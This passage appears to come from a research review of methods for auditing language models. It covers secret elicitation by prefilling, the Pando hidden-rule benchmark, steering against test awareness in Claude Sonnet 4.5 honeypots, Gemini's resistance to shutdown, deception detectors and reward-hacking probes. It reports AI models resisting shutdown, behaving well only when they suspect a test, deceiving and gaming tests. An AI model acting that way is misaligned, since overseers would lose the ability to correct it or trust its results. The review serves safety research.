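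With ten guesses, an agent can also be right by luck. An agent that had never spoken to the model could list common chatbot faults, such as flattery, agreeing with users who are wrong, encouraging emotional attachment and cheating on programming tests. Those four are among the 14 planted behaviours, so the agent would score 29 per cent if the grader accepted them. In practice, agents did not seem to benefit this much. With ordinary chat, they identified the habit of agreeing with users in only 17 of 64 audits, and they would have done better by including it in every list. Running an agent with no access to the model would directly measure how much guessing helps.

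Grading can also favour one type of tool. For the NLA experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which the earlier rules had undervalued. The change was reasonable, since an agent without training data could hardly have won otherwise, but it can only have helped agents with tools for looking inside the model.

AuditBench does not measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour, and the instructions tell the agent so. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included harmless models in a blind test of Anthropic's auditing methods. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. That is even fewer harmless models than the 13 clean ones in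 the test of Microsoft's scanner, so the result is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. The saboteurs were also not trained to conceal their behaviour.

The way researchers implant a behaviour may matter more than any of this. When it changed, automated text completion went from nearly always working to usually failing. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) likewise concludes that how easily interpretability methods work on a model organism depends strongly on its training. Narrow fine-tuning already leaves readable traces, and training on documents that describe the behaviour leaves something even easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on several kinds of model, because nobody knows which kind is most like a future model with a hidden aim. Such a model would probably not have been trained on thousands of documents about its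 own aim, so the models trained on conversations are more relevant. On the harder half of those models, no tool worked much better than chatting with the model.

The two tests also differ in that AuditBench requires agents to find out what a model does, while the 2025 game requires them to find out why. An agent can discover a behaviour by getting the model to produce it and noticing it, which black-box tools are good at. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how many of the model's odd habits each agent had found, NLAs made no significant difference, but they did help agents identify the motive behind the habits. A test that scores only behaviours would have missed that benefit.

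## Recovering secrets and hidden rules when a model will not explain itself

In an auditing game, the investigator can ask the model anything, so when she wins with a white-box tool, it is hard to tell how much the tool helped. Two narrower tasks make this easier to judge. In secret elicitation, a model has learned one fact and refuses to state it, and researchers compare ways of extracting it. In Pando, a model follows a hidden rule, and the researchers control its statements about the rule.

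### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned three kinds of model to use information without revealing it. The first plays Taboo, giving hints about a secret word such as "gold" that it must never write. The second receives an ordinary question with an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text. It follows the instruction, for example by answering in telegram style, but will not decode it. The third answers as if it knew the user's gender but denies knowing it.

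A small language model acted as the auditor. It knew what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from a single exchange with the audited model, plus extra evidence from one elicitation method. In the harder version of the test, the exchange was a direct demand for the secret, which the audited model usually refused. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses for the word and the gender. For the instruction, it shows how similar the best of five guesses was to the real instruction.

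| Evidence given to the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Words whose vectors resemble the activations | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Descriptions of active SAE features | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Answers given with random noise in the activations | 1 | 17 | 57 |
| Prefilled answer | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| Prefilled user message | 7 | 97 | 98 |

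The white-box tools did find information about the secrets. Cywiński and colleagues checked this on ordinary questions by running the same tools on the original model, which had no secret. SAE descriptions from the gender model raised the auditor's accuracy from 52 to 85 per cent, while with descriptions from the original model it was 50 per cent. In the Taboo game, the auditor's accuracy was 42 per cent with the hints alone, and three of the four tools raised it to about 85 per cent.

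Those Taboo results were even better in an earlier draft, because the researchers had fine-tuned the Taboo and gender models only on data related to their secrets. This biased the Taboo model's activations towards the secret word, much as narrow fine-tuning left traces in the models trained on cake documents. The researchers then mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data and repeated the experiments.

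### The strength of prefilling

Prefilling still beat every white-box tool on two of the three secrets. The researchers wrote the opening of the model's answer, such as a promise to state the user's gender followed by "your gender is", and let the model finish the sentence. The model had been trained to refuse, but it is unlikely to do so partway through a sentence that has begun to give the answer. Prefilling the user's next message, a technique adapted from the 2025 auditing game, worked at least as well.

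A model with no secret would also complete "your gender is" with one gender or the other. The experiment controls for this by including both a model that assumes the user is a woman and one that assumes the user is a man. Giving the same answer for both models would be right for one and wrong for the other, for an average accuracy of 50 per cent. An auditor with a single unfamiliar model has no such check and could easily mistake an ordinary completion for evidence of a secret.

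The success of prefilling also depends on the exact wording of the opening. On validation questions for the gender model, ten similar openings had success rates from 45 to 88 per cent, and the researchers used the best one in the main test. They could identify it only because they knew the secret. But they also used known secrets to tune the white-box tools, for instance to choose which layer to read, so the comparison does not obviously favour prefilling.

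Standard prefilling failed on the Taboo model, which often completed the sentence with a wrong word, such as "secret". Training seems to have suppressed the English token for the secret word rather than the concept. Asking for the word in another language did not work by itself, but it worked very well when combined with prefilling. Someone who had tried only standard prefilling might have concluded that a white-box tool was necessary.

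Outside auditors can't always prefill an answer. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which trains models to report their own hidden objectives, compares this training with prefilling. Of the commercial services it considered, only Anthropic's allowed prefilling, so on OpenAI's models the researchers had to use a weaker attack that fills in earlier turns of the conversation. This could be a reason to develop other tools for outside auditors, but not white-box ones, since an auditor who can't prefill an answer probably can't access the activations either, while the developer can do both.

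### A secret that nobody planted for the test

Secrets planted by brief fine-tuning may be unusually easy to extract. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to avoid politically sensitive subjects. These models often refuse or give false answers when asked about the treatment of Uyghurs or the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They occasionally answer correctly, so they must have learned at least some of the facts.

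The test has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. For two Qwen3 models, the most reliable methods were showing the model 16 questions with truthful answers first, fine-tuning it on honest answers about unrelated subjects, and abandoning the chat format so that the model continues a document. The smaller model revealed 26 per cent of the facts in ten ordinary answers to each question, and 73 per cent after honesty fine-tuning. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights but not an understanding of them. The researchers also tried an SAE and found no evidence that it extracted the facts effectively. Most of the features that looked informative only responded to words already in the text.

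Prefilling the user's message worked best on the planted secrets, but it made these models less honest than they were without any intervention. The larger model usually finished the user's message and then wrote another censored answer. A ranking of elicitation methods based on planted secrets therefore may not hold for real secrets, even when all the methods are black-box.

The extra realism makes the answer key less certain. Casademunt and colleagues took the facts from another company's model, GPT-4.1-mini, and used a third model to check them. The facts may well be true, but nobody knows which of them Qwen learned. If a fact never appears in Qwen's answers, Qwen might be withholding it or might never have learned it.

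### The elicitation confounder

If researchers had tested only the SAE on the gender model, they would have correctly reported that it raised the auditor's success from 50 to 87 per cent on a secret the model refused to reveal. But prefilling one sentence achieves 95 per cent, so an auditor would have no reason to use the SAE. The result would also be weak evidence of the SAE's value on models where prefilling fails, which is the case that matters for safety. The SAE might work only on secrets that the model is close to revealing anyway.

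In a longer investigation, researchers can also credit a tool with what the investigator learned by questioning the model. Zhong and colleagues designed Pando to prevent this elicitation confounder. Each investigator sees the same ten inputs and the model's answers to them, and gets at most one other source of evidence about those ten. *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, a blog post by one of the developers, contrasts this with AuditBench, where the black-box agent Petri had a large budget but the SAE tool covered a fixed set of 50 prompts.

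Pando's 720 models make one of three decisions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Every input has ten fields, such as a car's price and colour. Five are numbers and five have two possible values. The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields, which is its depth. For each decision and depth, the researchers trained 20 models in each of three conditions:

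- **No explanation.** The model learns only to answer yes or no.
- **Faithful explanation.** It also learns to give the real reason.
- **Misleading explanation.** It gives the right answer, but learns to justify it with a different rule that shares no fields with the real one.

One policy rule, for example, depends on the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk. When oversight is low, logging is off, and the risk is 90 out of 100, the answer is yes. In Zhong and colleagues' illustration, a faithful model explains this answer with those three facts. A misleading model explains the same answer with three other facts that are true of the input but don't affect the decision: the user is unauthorised, the request is complex, and the user's trust score is low.

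### One rule from start to finish

The following example uses a model that recommends a car if its fuel economy, in miles per gallon (mpg), is low enough. The researchers trained it on 100,000 car descriptions in about a thousand different wordings, without explanations. They kept a model only if it followed its rule on more than 95 per cent of validation cases. The investigation then had five steps:

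1. **Queries.** The investigator saw the model's answers for ten cars chosen at random from a set of 100. The model had rejected six cars with between 35 and 59 mpg and accepted four with between 25 and 30.
2. **Tool output.** A white-box tool scored how much each field affected each answer. On average fuel economy scored 20.7, horsepower 9.8, year 7.0 and colour 1.5.
3. **Finding the rule.** GPT-5.1 read the ten answers and the scores, and proposed that the model says yes if and only if the car does 32 mpg or less.
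4. **Prediction.** GPT-4.1 applied this rule to the other 90 cars. A 2019 Toyota with 25 mpg, for instance, should get a yes.
5. **Scoring.** The predictions matched the model's own answers 97 per cent of the time.

The few errors probably occur because the threshold is slightly wrong (the ten cars fit any threshold from 30 to just under 35) or because the model doesn't always follow the rule.

The tool was hardly necessary here, because a patient reader could find the same rule in the ten answers. Averaging the field scores also hides some inconsistency. For one accepted car with 30 mpg, price scored 6.5 and fuel economy only 2.5. This example comes from an improved investigator that also saw a list of simple candidate rules and the explanations the model gave when the start of its answer was prefilled. In the main experiments the prefilled text was just "yes, because" or "no, because",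 but this investigator added the name of any field that scored far above the others. For one rejected car it supplied "no, because the mpg" and the model added only "is 35", so the explanation did not show which field mattered. Even so, the blog post acknowledges that models trained without explanations sometimes give relevant information when asked for a reason.

Deeper rules are much harder to find. In another example, the answer depended on colour, horsepower and drivetrain, but the improved investigator missed horsepower and proposed that the model accepts white cars with front-wheel drive. This rule explained most of the ten answers but predicted only 75 per cent of the new ones. A tree of depth four has 16 possible endpoints, so ten queries cannot reach them all.

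### How much a tool could add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can improve the predictions:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | The queries and the model's answers to them |
| V | Any explanation obtained from the model |
| W | The output of the white-box tool |
| X | A new input |
| Y | The model's answer to X, yes or no |
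| Acc* | The accuracy of the best possible predictor, given X and the information in brackets |
| I(Y; W \| D, V, X) | Conditional mutual information: how much W reveals about Y, on average, to someone who already knows D, V and X |

If the information is 0.005 nats, then

√(½ × 0.005) = √0.0025 = 0.05

so the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most five percentage points. A nat is a unit of information, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. Less than one per cent of that is therefore enough to allow a five-point gain. If W reveals nothing about Y that D, V and X have not already revealed, the gain must be zero.

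The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always chooses the likelier answer. Suppose that D, V and X make a yes 60 per cent likely, so that predicting yes is right 60 per cent of the time. If W raises the probability to 70 per cent, accuracy also rises by ten points. Over all cases, the gain in accuracy cannot exceed the average change in probability. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits that average change to the square root of half the information.

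This bound applies to ideal predictors, which GPT-5.1 is not. Ten labelled examples already rule out many decision trees, but GPT-5.1 may miss some of what they imply. A tool's output can then improve its predictions by pointing to the right field, even if a perfect reasoner could have worked out everything in that output from the examples. A measured gain of five points therefore does not prove that the tool supplied 0.005 nats of new information. A tool could also supply useful information that GPT-5.1 fails to use.

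### Results

The table shows the percentage of new answers predicted correctly, averaged over the three decisions and four depths. Each figure has a 90 per cent confidence interval of about 2 points either way.

| Evidence in addition to the ten answers | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Explanation obtained by prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
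| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a search program replaces GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

The gradient method uses the simplest kind of saliency map, applied to words instead of pixels. It scores each word's influence on the model's preference for yes over no, then adds up the scores for each field. Relevance patching is a variant that changes how the calculation passes back through the network. These two methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points when explanations were missing or misleading. The other white-box tools made little or no difference.

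The faithful condition shows the elicitation confounder. Relevance patching added 6.4 points over the ten answers alone, its best result in any condition. A study that made only this comparison could present it as a success for interpretability. But getting the model to explain itself added 8.8 points, even though investigators read only the first ten tokens of each explanation. In the misleading condition, the explanations slightly hurt performance, and investigators who read them named the false rule's fields more often than chance.

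The last row gives reason for caution about the gains. The search program generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with the ten answers, and predicts by a vote among the rest. It uses no information from inside the model, yet in the misleading condition it scored 78.5 per cent, almost the same as relevance patching. The program has an advantage over GPT-5.1 because it considers only decision trees, and the rule is one. Even so, its score shows that GPT-5.1 was not making full use of the ten answers. Some of the gain from relevance patching may therefore come from better use of the answers GPT-5.1 already had.

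But relevance patching does provide some new information. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well each investigator identified the fields in the rule, using F1, which penalises both missed fields and wrongly included ones. Without explanations, relevance patching scored 78 per cent, compared with 68 for the search program and 62 for GPT-5.1 with the answers alone. For rules of depth four, it raised GPT-5.1's F1 score from 34 to 57 per cent, while prediction accuracy rose only from 57 to 61. Knowing which fields matter is of limited use for prediction without knowing the thresholds and how the fields combine.

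The tools help most when queries are scarce. With three queries instead of ten, relevance patching was about 10 points ahead of the answers alone in the conditions without faithful explanations, and its lead shrank as the number of queries grew. Zhong and colleagues also did not let investigators choose their queries. Someone who could choose them might change one field at a time and see when the answer changes. The researchers used this method to confirm which fields mattered, giving each field 10,000 random values while holding the others fixed. So with enough queries, the fields are easy to find without looking inside the model. The limit on queries makes sense as a stand-in for cases where auditors can't produce the informative inputs, such as a genuine opportunity for a model to escape, but it makes less sense for a model that decides which cars to buy.

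### What is present and what matters

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave to the five two-valued fields in 80 car models. A useful score should be high when a field is part of the hidden rule and low when it isn't. They measured how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field was being scored, and how much more depended on whether that field was in the rule.

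| Tool | Explained by which field it is | Further share explained by whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Gradient | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| SAE features, ranked to favour rare ones | 33% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The researchers call this the difference between task representation and decision computation. A model that reads about a white BMW represents the colour and the brand whether or not they affect its answer. Most of the tools showed what the model represented. In one SAE variant, descriptions of the active features mentioned a car's condition about 123 times on average when condition was in the rule and 110 times when it wasn't, and never mentioned colour in either case. Relevance patching gave colour an average score of 10.0 when it was in the rule and 1.8 when it wasn't.

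This may also explain why SAEs did well on the gender secret and badly on Pando. The gender model has to represent a concept that the user never mentioned, so an active feature for "female" is informative by itself. In Pando, all the concepts are in the input, and the secret is how the model combines them. A list of active features doesn't show how they are combined, even if every description is accurate.

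The feature descriptions may also be at fault. The researchers scored the SAEs by looking for features whose descriptions mentioned a field, so they would have missed a relevant feature with a bad description. In AxBench, bad descriptions had already made SAEs look worse at steering than they were. The analysis therefore shows that the SAE output was uninformative as investigators received it, but not that the features contain no information about the decision.

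An AI research agent searched for better methods by trying 78 versions of the investigator in about 25 hours, including many that used SAE features, attention weights or probes. The best version did only slightly better than relevance patching, predicting 82.7 per cent of the car decisions compared with 80.7 per cent. The improvement came mostly from a better prompt and from the list of candidate rules, which a program derived from the ten answers.

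### Is Pando a favourable setting?

Zhong and colleagues argue that the failures should be taken seriously because the setting is favourable, and in several ways it is. Investigators know that a rule exists, the input names every possible factor, and the model makes a single decision. The blog post recommends trusting the negative results more than the positive ones because the setting particularly suits gradient methods. Each field corresponds to specific words, so adding up those words' scores gives the field's importance. If a model's decision depended on whether it thought it was being tested, there might be no particular words to score.

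The negative results also have limits. A rule planted in a small model by brief fine-tuning may be harder for an SAE to reveal than an aim formed over a large model's whole training, because the small model can follow the rule by using its existing concepts in a new way. A hidden aim might involve concepts that stand out because nothing in the conversation calls for them, as with the gender secret. Failure in Pando is therefore strong evidence against using these tools, in their current form, to find out how a model weighs the facts it is given, but weaker evidence against using them to find an aim that the conversation doesn't mention.

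The training method could matter too. When Zhong and colleagues retrained some of the car models with general text mixed in, relevance patching stayed ahead. With ordinary web text, the logit lens did about 4 points better than the answers alone, but this comparison used only 60 models, so the difference may be due to chance. *How to train your model organism* (2026) extends the check, applying Pando's procedure with nine tools to 80 rules, each in an original and a retrained model. Keeping the rule fixed while changing the training is a good way to separate the rule's difficulty from the effects of how researchers planted it. Zhong and colleagues suggest changing the rules as well, so that a decision depends on something the input only implies. That would remove the gradient methods' advantage, and there might be a feature for an SAE to find.

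## Behaviours found in real models: test awareness, shutdown resistance, lying and cheating

Researchers had planted the secrets and hidden rules through training, so they could score methods exactly, but the results also depended on how the planting was done. Behaviour that a model shows without such training avoids this problem and is closer to what a safety team would face. But it comes with no answer key, so researchers have to work out what the behaviour is before they can judge a method for explaining it.

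### A perfect score on a safety test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 honeypots, invented situations in which an AI agent has a reason to do something wrong and a chance to get away with it. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved about 11 per cent of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 never did. But more than 80 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 also remarked that the situation looked like a test, so it might have behaved well only because it noticed it was being tested.

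Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the company investigated test awareness. Models rarely do anything harmful once they have mentioned a test. Discarding the answers that mention one and counting the rest works only if a model always voices its suspicions, so Anthropic looked for signs of suspicion in the activations. It trained an SAE on a version of the model saved partway through the later stages of training, and compared an early version with the final one. On the honeypots, the feature whose activation had grown most was one for fake or suspicious content. Anthropic measured this on the prompts alone, so the feature could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests.

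The researchers then tried to remove the suspicion by steering. They collected 14 vectors that might represent it. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as

v = h("The following is a fictional scenario.") − h("The following is a real scenario.")

where h is the activation at the last token. They subtracted one vector at a time at every token and repeated the honeypots. Every vector made the model mention tests much less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8 or 9 per cent at most, and with most of the vectors it was between 1 and 5 per cent or still zero. According to Google DeepMind, whose essay on pragmatic interpretability opens with this case, the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, so years of work on SAEs had not produced a better direction.

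The effect was smaller on two other sets of tests.

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the vector |
| Opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Opportunities for financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind's team concluded that the original tests had measured awareness of evaluation instead of alignment. Anthropic's figures support a weaker conclusion. Even with the most damaging vector, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on the honeypots less often than Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 had also sabotaged research more than 40 per cent of the time. Test awareness therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement. The Google DeepMind team also describes Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic found no evidence of such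 a strategy, and suggests that noticing a test may just remind the model of its principles. When steered, Sonnet 4.5 mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue aims of its own.

### What the controls can rule out

The rise from 0 to 8 per cent has another possible explanation. Perhaps Sonnet 4.5 would behave well even in a situation it took to be real, and the steering vector itself caused the bad behaviour. Suppose the vector is a mixture

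v = a + b

where a represents the suspicion of a test and b represents ethical caution. Subtracting v removes both, and the model may misbehave because it has lost b.

Anthropic's main control was to subtract ten SAE features chosen at random. This reduced the model's talk of tests by a smaller amount, and the model took no misaligned actions. The control makes it unlikely that any strong disturbance would have had the same effect, but it cannot exclude the mixture, because a random feature probably contains neither a nor b. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot definitively rule out the mixture, but considers it less likely because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad conduct and the SAE features do not seem to represent ethics.

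The control also fits some vectors better than others. Anthropic scaled the random features to the same length as the suspicious ones, but did not standardise the vectors made from pairs of prompts. A fairer control for those would be a vector of equal length made from a pair of prompts about something irrelevant. According to the news site gentic.news, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried irrelevant pairs on GLM-5, an open Chinese model, in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone. The irrelevant vectors changed its behaviour as much as those meant to represent test awareness. If the same is true of Sonnet 4.5, the results from its prompt-pair vectors are hard to interpret.

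Another Anthropic experiment avoids the problem because it involves no steering. The researchers sampled ten answers to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model, which sometimes misbehaved. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the features for fake and fictional content were slightly more active when the model behaved well. These features predicted its behaviour only slightly better than chance. This is some evidence that unspoken suspicion affects the model's behaviour without steering, though the effect appears small.

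The financial-crime results are also weak evidence against the mixture. We might expect a vector that made the model less ethical to cause some crimes there too, but those scenarios may have been less tempting. A more direct check would be to train a model to behave equally well whether or not it suspects a test, then subtract the vector. Any misbehaviour would then have to come from the vector.

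Google DeepMind's team points out that several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to commit blackmail. Such a vector might remove the remarks but leave the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Or it might remove the suspicion too, and the model might behave well anyway. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by counting the remarks, so the count is a poor measure of whether steering has worked. They also should not choose whichever vector produces the most misconduct, since that would favour vectors that add misconduct. Anthropic tuned the strength of its steering partly to maximise the visible effects, which leaves some room for this kind of bias.

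Results on other models are mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study of open models, found that steering test awareness changed how the models handled harmful requests, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between them. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing awareness in a version of Llama 3.3 left its rate of self-preserving answers almost unchanged, while steering towards awareness lowered the rate from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. The unsteered model used words associated with test awareness in only 0.8 per cent of its answers, so there may have been little awareness to suppress.

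Changing the prompt may sometimes be enough to remove test awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Deleting instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. Steering should have to beat this baseline. Changing the prompt might not work on a model that recognises tests by subtler signs, such as text written by another language model. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so often recognised that it was being tested, according to a system card extract quoted by the blogger Simon Willison.

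### Why Gemini resisted being switched off

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates the cause of this behaviour, which could look like a survival instinct, in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The model had to solve maths problems by repeatedly running a command that supplied the next one, and submit its answers at the end. On the third call, a message warned that running the command again would shut the machine down. If the model ran it again as instructed, it could not submit its answers. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it ran the command immediately. They counted saving its work first or trying to submit early as resistance, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

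The researchers read the reasoning the model wrote after the warning. When it did not comply, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. It often wrote about whether the shutdown was part of the puzzle. This suggested that the instructions did not make clear which one mattered more, so the researchers changed them.

| What the researchers told the model | Complied at once |
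|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may appear, and it should comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it after its operators wipe it | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after it submits its answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 attempts. The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 attempts each. The researchers used the written reasoning only to form a hypothesis, which they then tested on the model's behaviour, so the experiment did not depend on the reasoning being an accurate account. Because they needed no access to activations, anyone proposing a white-box method for this kind of question should first try reading the reasoning and editing the prompt.

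The 100 per cent figures do not rule out rare resistance. A model that resisted 0.3 per cent of the time would show no resistance in about one in 20 experiments of 1,000 attempts each. Palisade's own clarified prompts reduced resistance without eliminating it, and they also worked less well than Google DeepMind's prompts in Google DeepMind's set-up. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with the clarification. Google DeepMind suspects that these models treat a shutdown script as a coding puzzle, but it could not investigate because the models are closed.

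A commenter on the study objected that a model that obeys a clear order may still have the reasoning people worry about. It may recognise that it cannot finish its task if it is switched off, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. On this view, each clarification fixes one case, and a model with a different task could apply the same reasoning to something its instructions don't mention. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish an assigned task is different from wanting to survive in any situation. The results could be explained without the second motive, so they were not evidence for it, though they did not rule it out.

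Both points seem right. The study explains why Gemini resisted here, but it does not show that similar behaviour would be harmless in a more capable agent. The version with the threat of deletion is also a poor test of a survival instinct, since Google DeepMind thinks the model may have understood that the threat wasn't real. The commenter who thought the original warning was clear enough compared it to being told to hand over your pen if someone asks for it during a quiz. The researchers thought an escape room was a better comparison, because a sudden announcement there is probably part of the game. Test awareness may have made this model resist, although it can also make a model behave well in a honeypot.

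### When a false statement is a lie

The shutdown researchers could check their explanation by changing an instruction. Establishing that a model is lying is harder, because a lie depends on what the model believes and is trying to do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the paper argues that the field lacks such examples.

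Several quite different processes can produce a false statement:

| Explanation | Example | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reflex | A model gives wrong answers to anyone called Alice because of its fine-tuning | Change what Alice appears to believe, and see whether the model adapts |
| Role-play | A model plays a guard who hides a security breach from the President | Tell it to stop role-playing |
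| Changed belief | Gemini's instructions state that it is Qwen, a different company's model | See whether it keeps the claim after being told to stop |
| Deliberate deception | A model underperforms on a test because it expects this to get it released | See whether it stops when failing would no longer help |

The guard scenario comes from MASK, an honesty benchmark that would count the false reassurance as dishonest. But Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the President in the style of a novel, starting with "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". It seems to have been writing fiction, and an author whose character lies is not trying to deceive the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most likely written prompts like this one, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

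When the researchers told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it nearly always dropped the characters from MASK and identified itself correctly, but it was very reluctant to give up the claim to be Qwen. It did not show this reluctance when it had been asked to "pretend" to be Qwen. The original instruction may therefore have changed what the model believed about itself. If so, its answer was false but sincere, and its answer in another conversation would be the wrong standard for judging whether it lied in this one.

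Another dataset seemed to avoid role-play by relying on a model's reluctance to help with weapons. The user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help make a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter. A model that knew the answer but chose a wrong one would appear to be deceiving the user. But Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do. Smith and colleagues think the model may have been trying to refuse while obeying the demand for a letter.

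Mislabelled examples can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose a test contains 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, of which 90 are role-play and 10 are strategic deception. A detector that recognises all the role-play but none of the strategic deception would catch 90 per cent of the transcripts while missing every case that matters for safety.

Researchers can sometimes tell that a model is being deceptive because it writes in its reasoning that it intends to mislead someone. But a detector tested only on such cases could miss a model that does not write its plans down. If researchers instead fine-tune a model to hold a known belief, they still have to check that it holds the belief, which is difficult if they have also trained the model to deny it. Backdoored models such as the sleeper agents may also lack the relevant belief, since their response to a trigger may be only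 a reflex.

Even with correct labels, there may be nothing to detect. A chess program may often win by moving one piece to uncover an attack by another, without having any component that represents this tactic. Each move could come from a general search for good positions. A model's deceptions might likewise have no shared internal cause. Smith and colleagues claim only that researchers cannot yet test whether detectors work on strategic deception, not that the detectors will fail. That is still a serious obstacle for anyone who would have to halt a model's release because of a detector's warning.

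### Probes for cheating

Cheating is easier to label than lying, because an agent that copies an answer key or edits a test leaves a record. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the developers did not intend, is also common. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents. The company, which develops interpretability tools, reports reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts. Its examples include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem. This definition is broad, because a model that reasons about hidden tests has not necessarily cheated,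 and a narrower definition could give much lower rates.

Goodfire built its probe from simple artificial code examples by taking the difference between average activations, as AxBench did. It then searched ordinary web text for passages that strongly activated the probe's direction. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to do well on a speed test, and another described a program that cheated at converting images by hiding information in them. Neither passage resembles the code examples, so the direction probably represents something like gaming a measure.

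That is good evidence about what the direction represents, but it does not show that the direction causes the cheating. A model may also represent the idea of cheating when it mentions a shortcut and then does the work properly. Such runs would be a useful control, since a probe that only detects the topic would give false positives on them.

Goodfire compared the probes with a language model that reads the agent's written reasoning. Goodfire reports that the probes caught cases this monitor missed and are much cheaper to run. The significance of this result depends on how the runs were labelled. If another language model labels them by reading the same reasoning, a case that only the probes detect may count as a false alarm. Labels based on what the agent did, such as opening a file of answers, would allow a fairer comparison.

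A simpler baseline can sometimes make a probe unnecessary. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment in which a small Qwen model learned arithmetic with a faulty grader. The grader also accepted the answer from reading every minus sign as a plus, so 25 − 12 could be 13 or 37. The prompt included this wrong answer as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time. A probe detected the copying with an AUC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the hint was right every time. Before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe did little better than chance. When the researcher required the model to show some working, hoping to produce a better-disguised cheat, it learned to do the arithmetic instead of cheating.

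Anyone can check a sum by recomputing it, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks where no such check exists. *HackTrace* (2026) is a more demanding test, with 173,561 recorded attempts at programming problems. It labels an attempt as cheating if the agent tried to cheat, whether or not it succeeded. If only successful cheating counted, a probe could learn to recognise successful programs instead. *HackTrace* also keeps training problems separate from test problems, because agents may cheat on nearly every attempt at an impossible problem. A probe could then score well by recognising the problem, much as the pneumonia classifier recognised the hospital.

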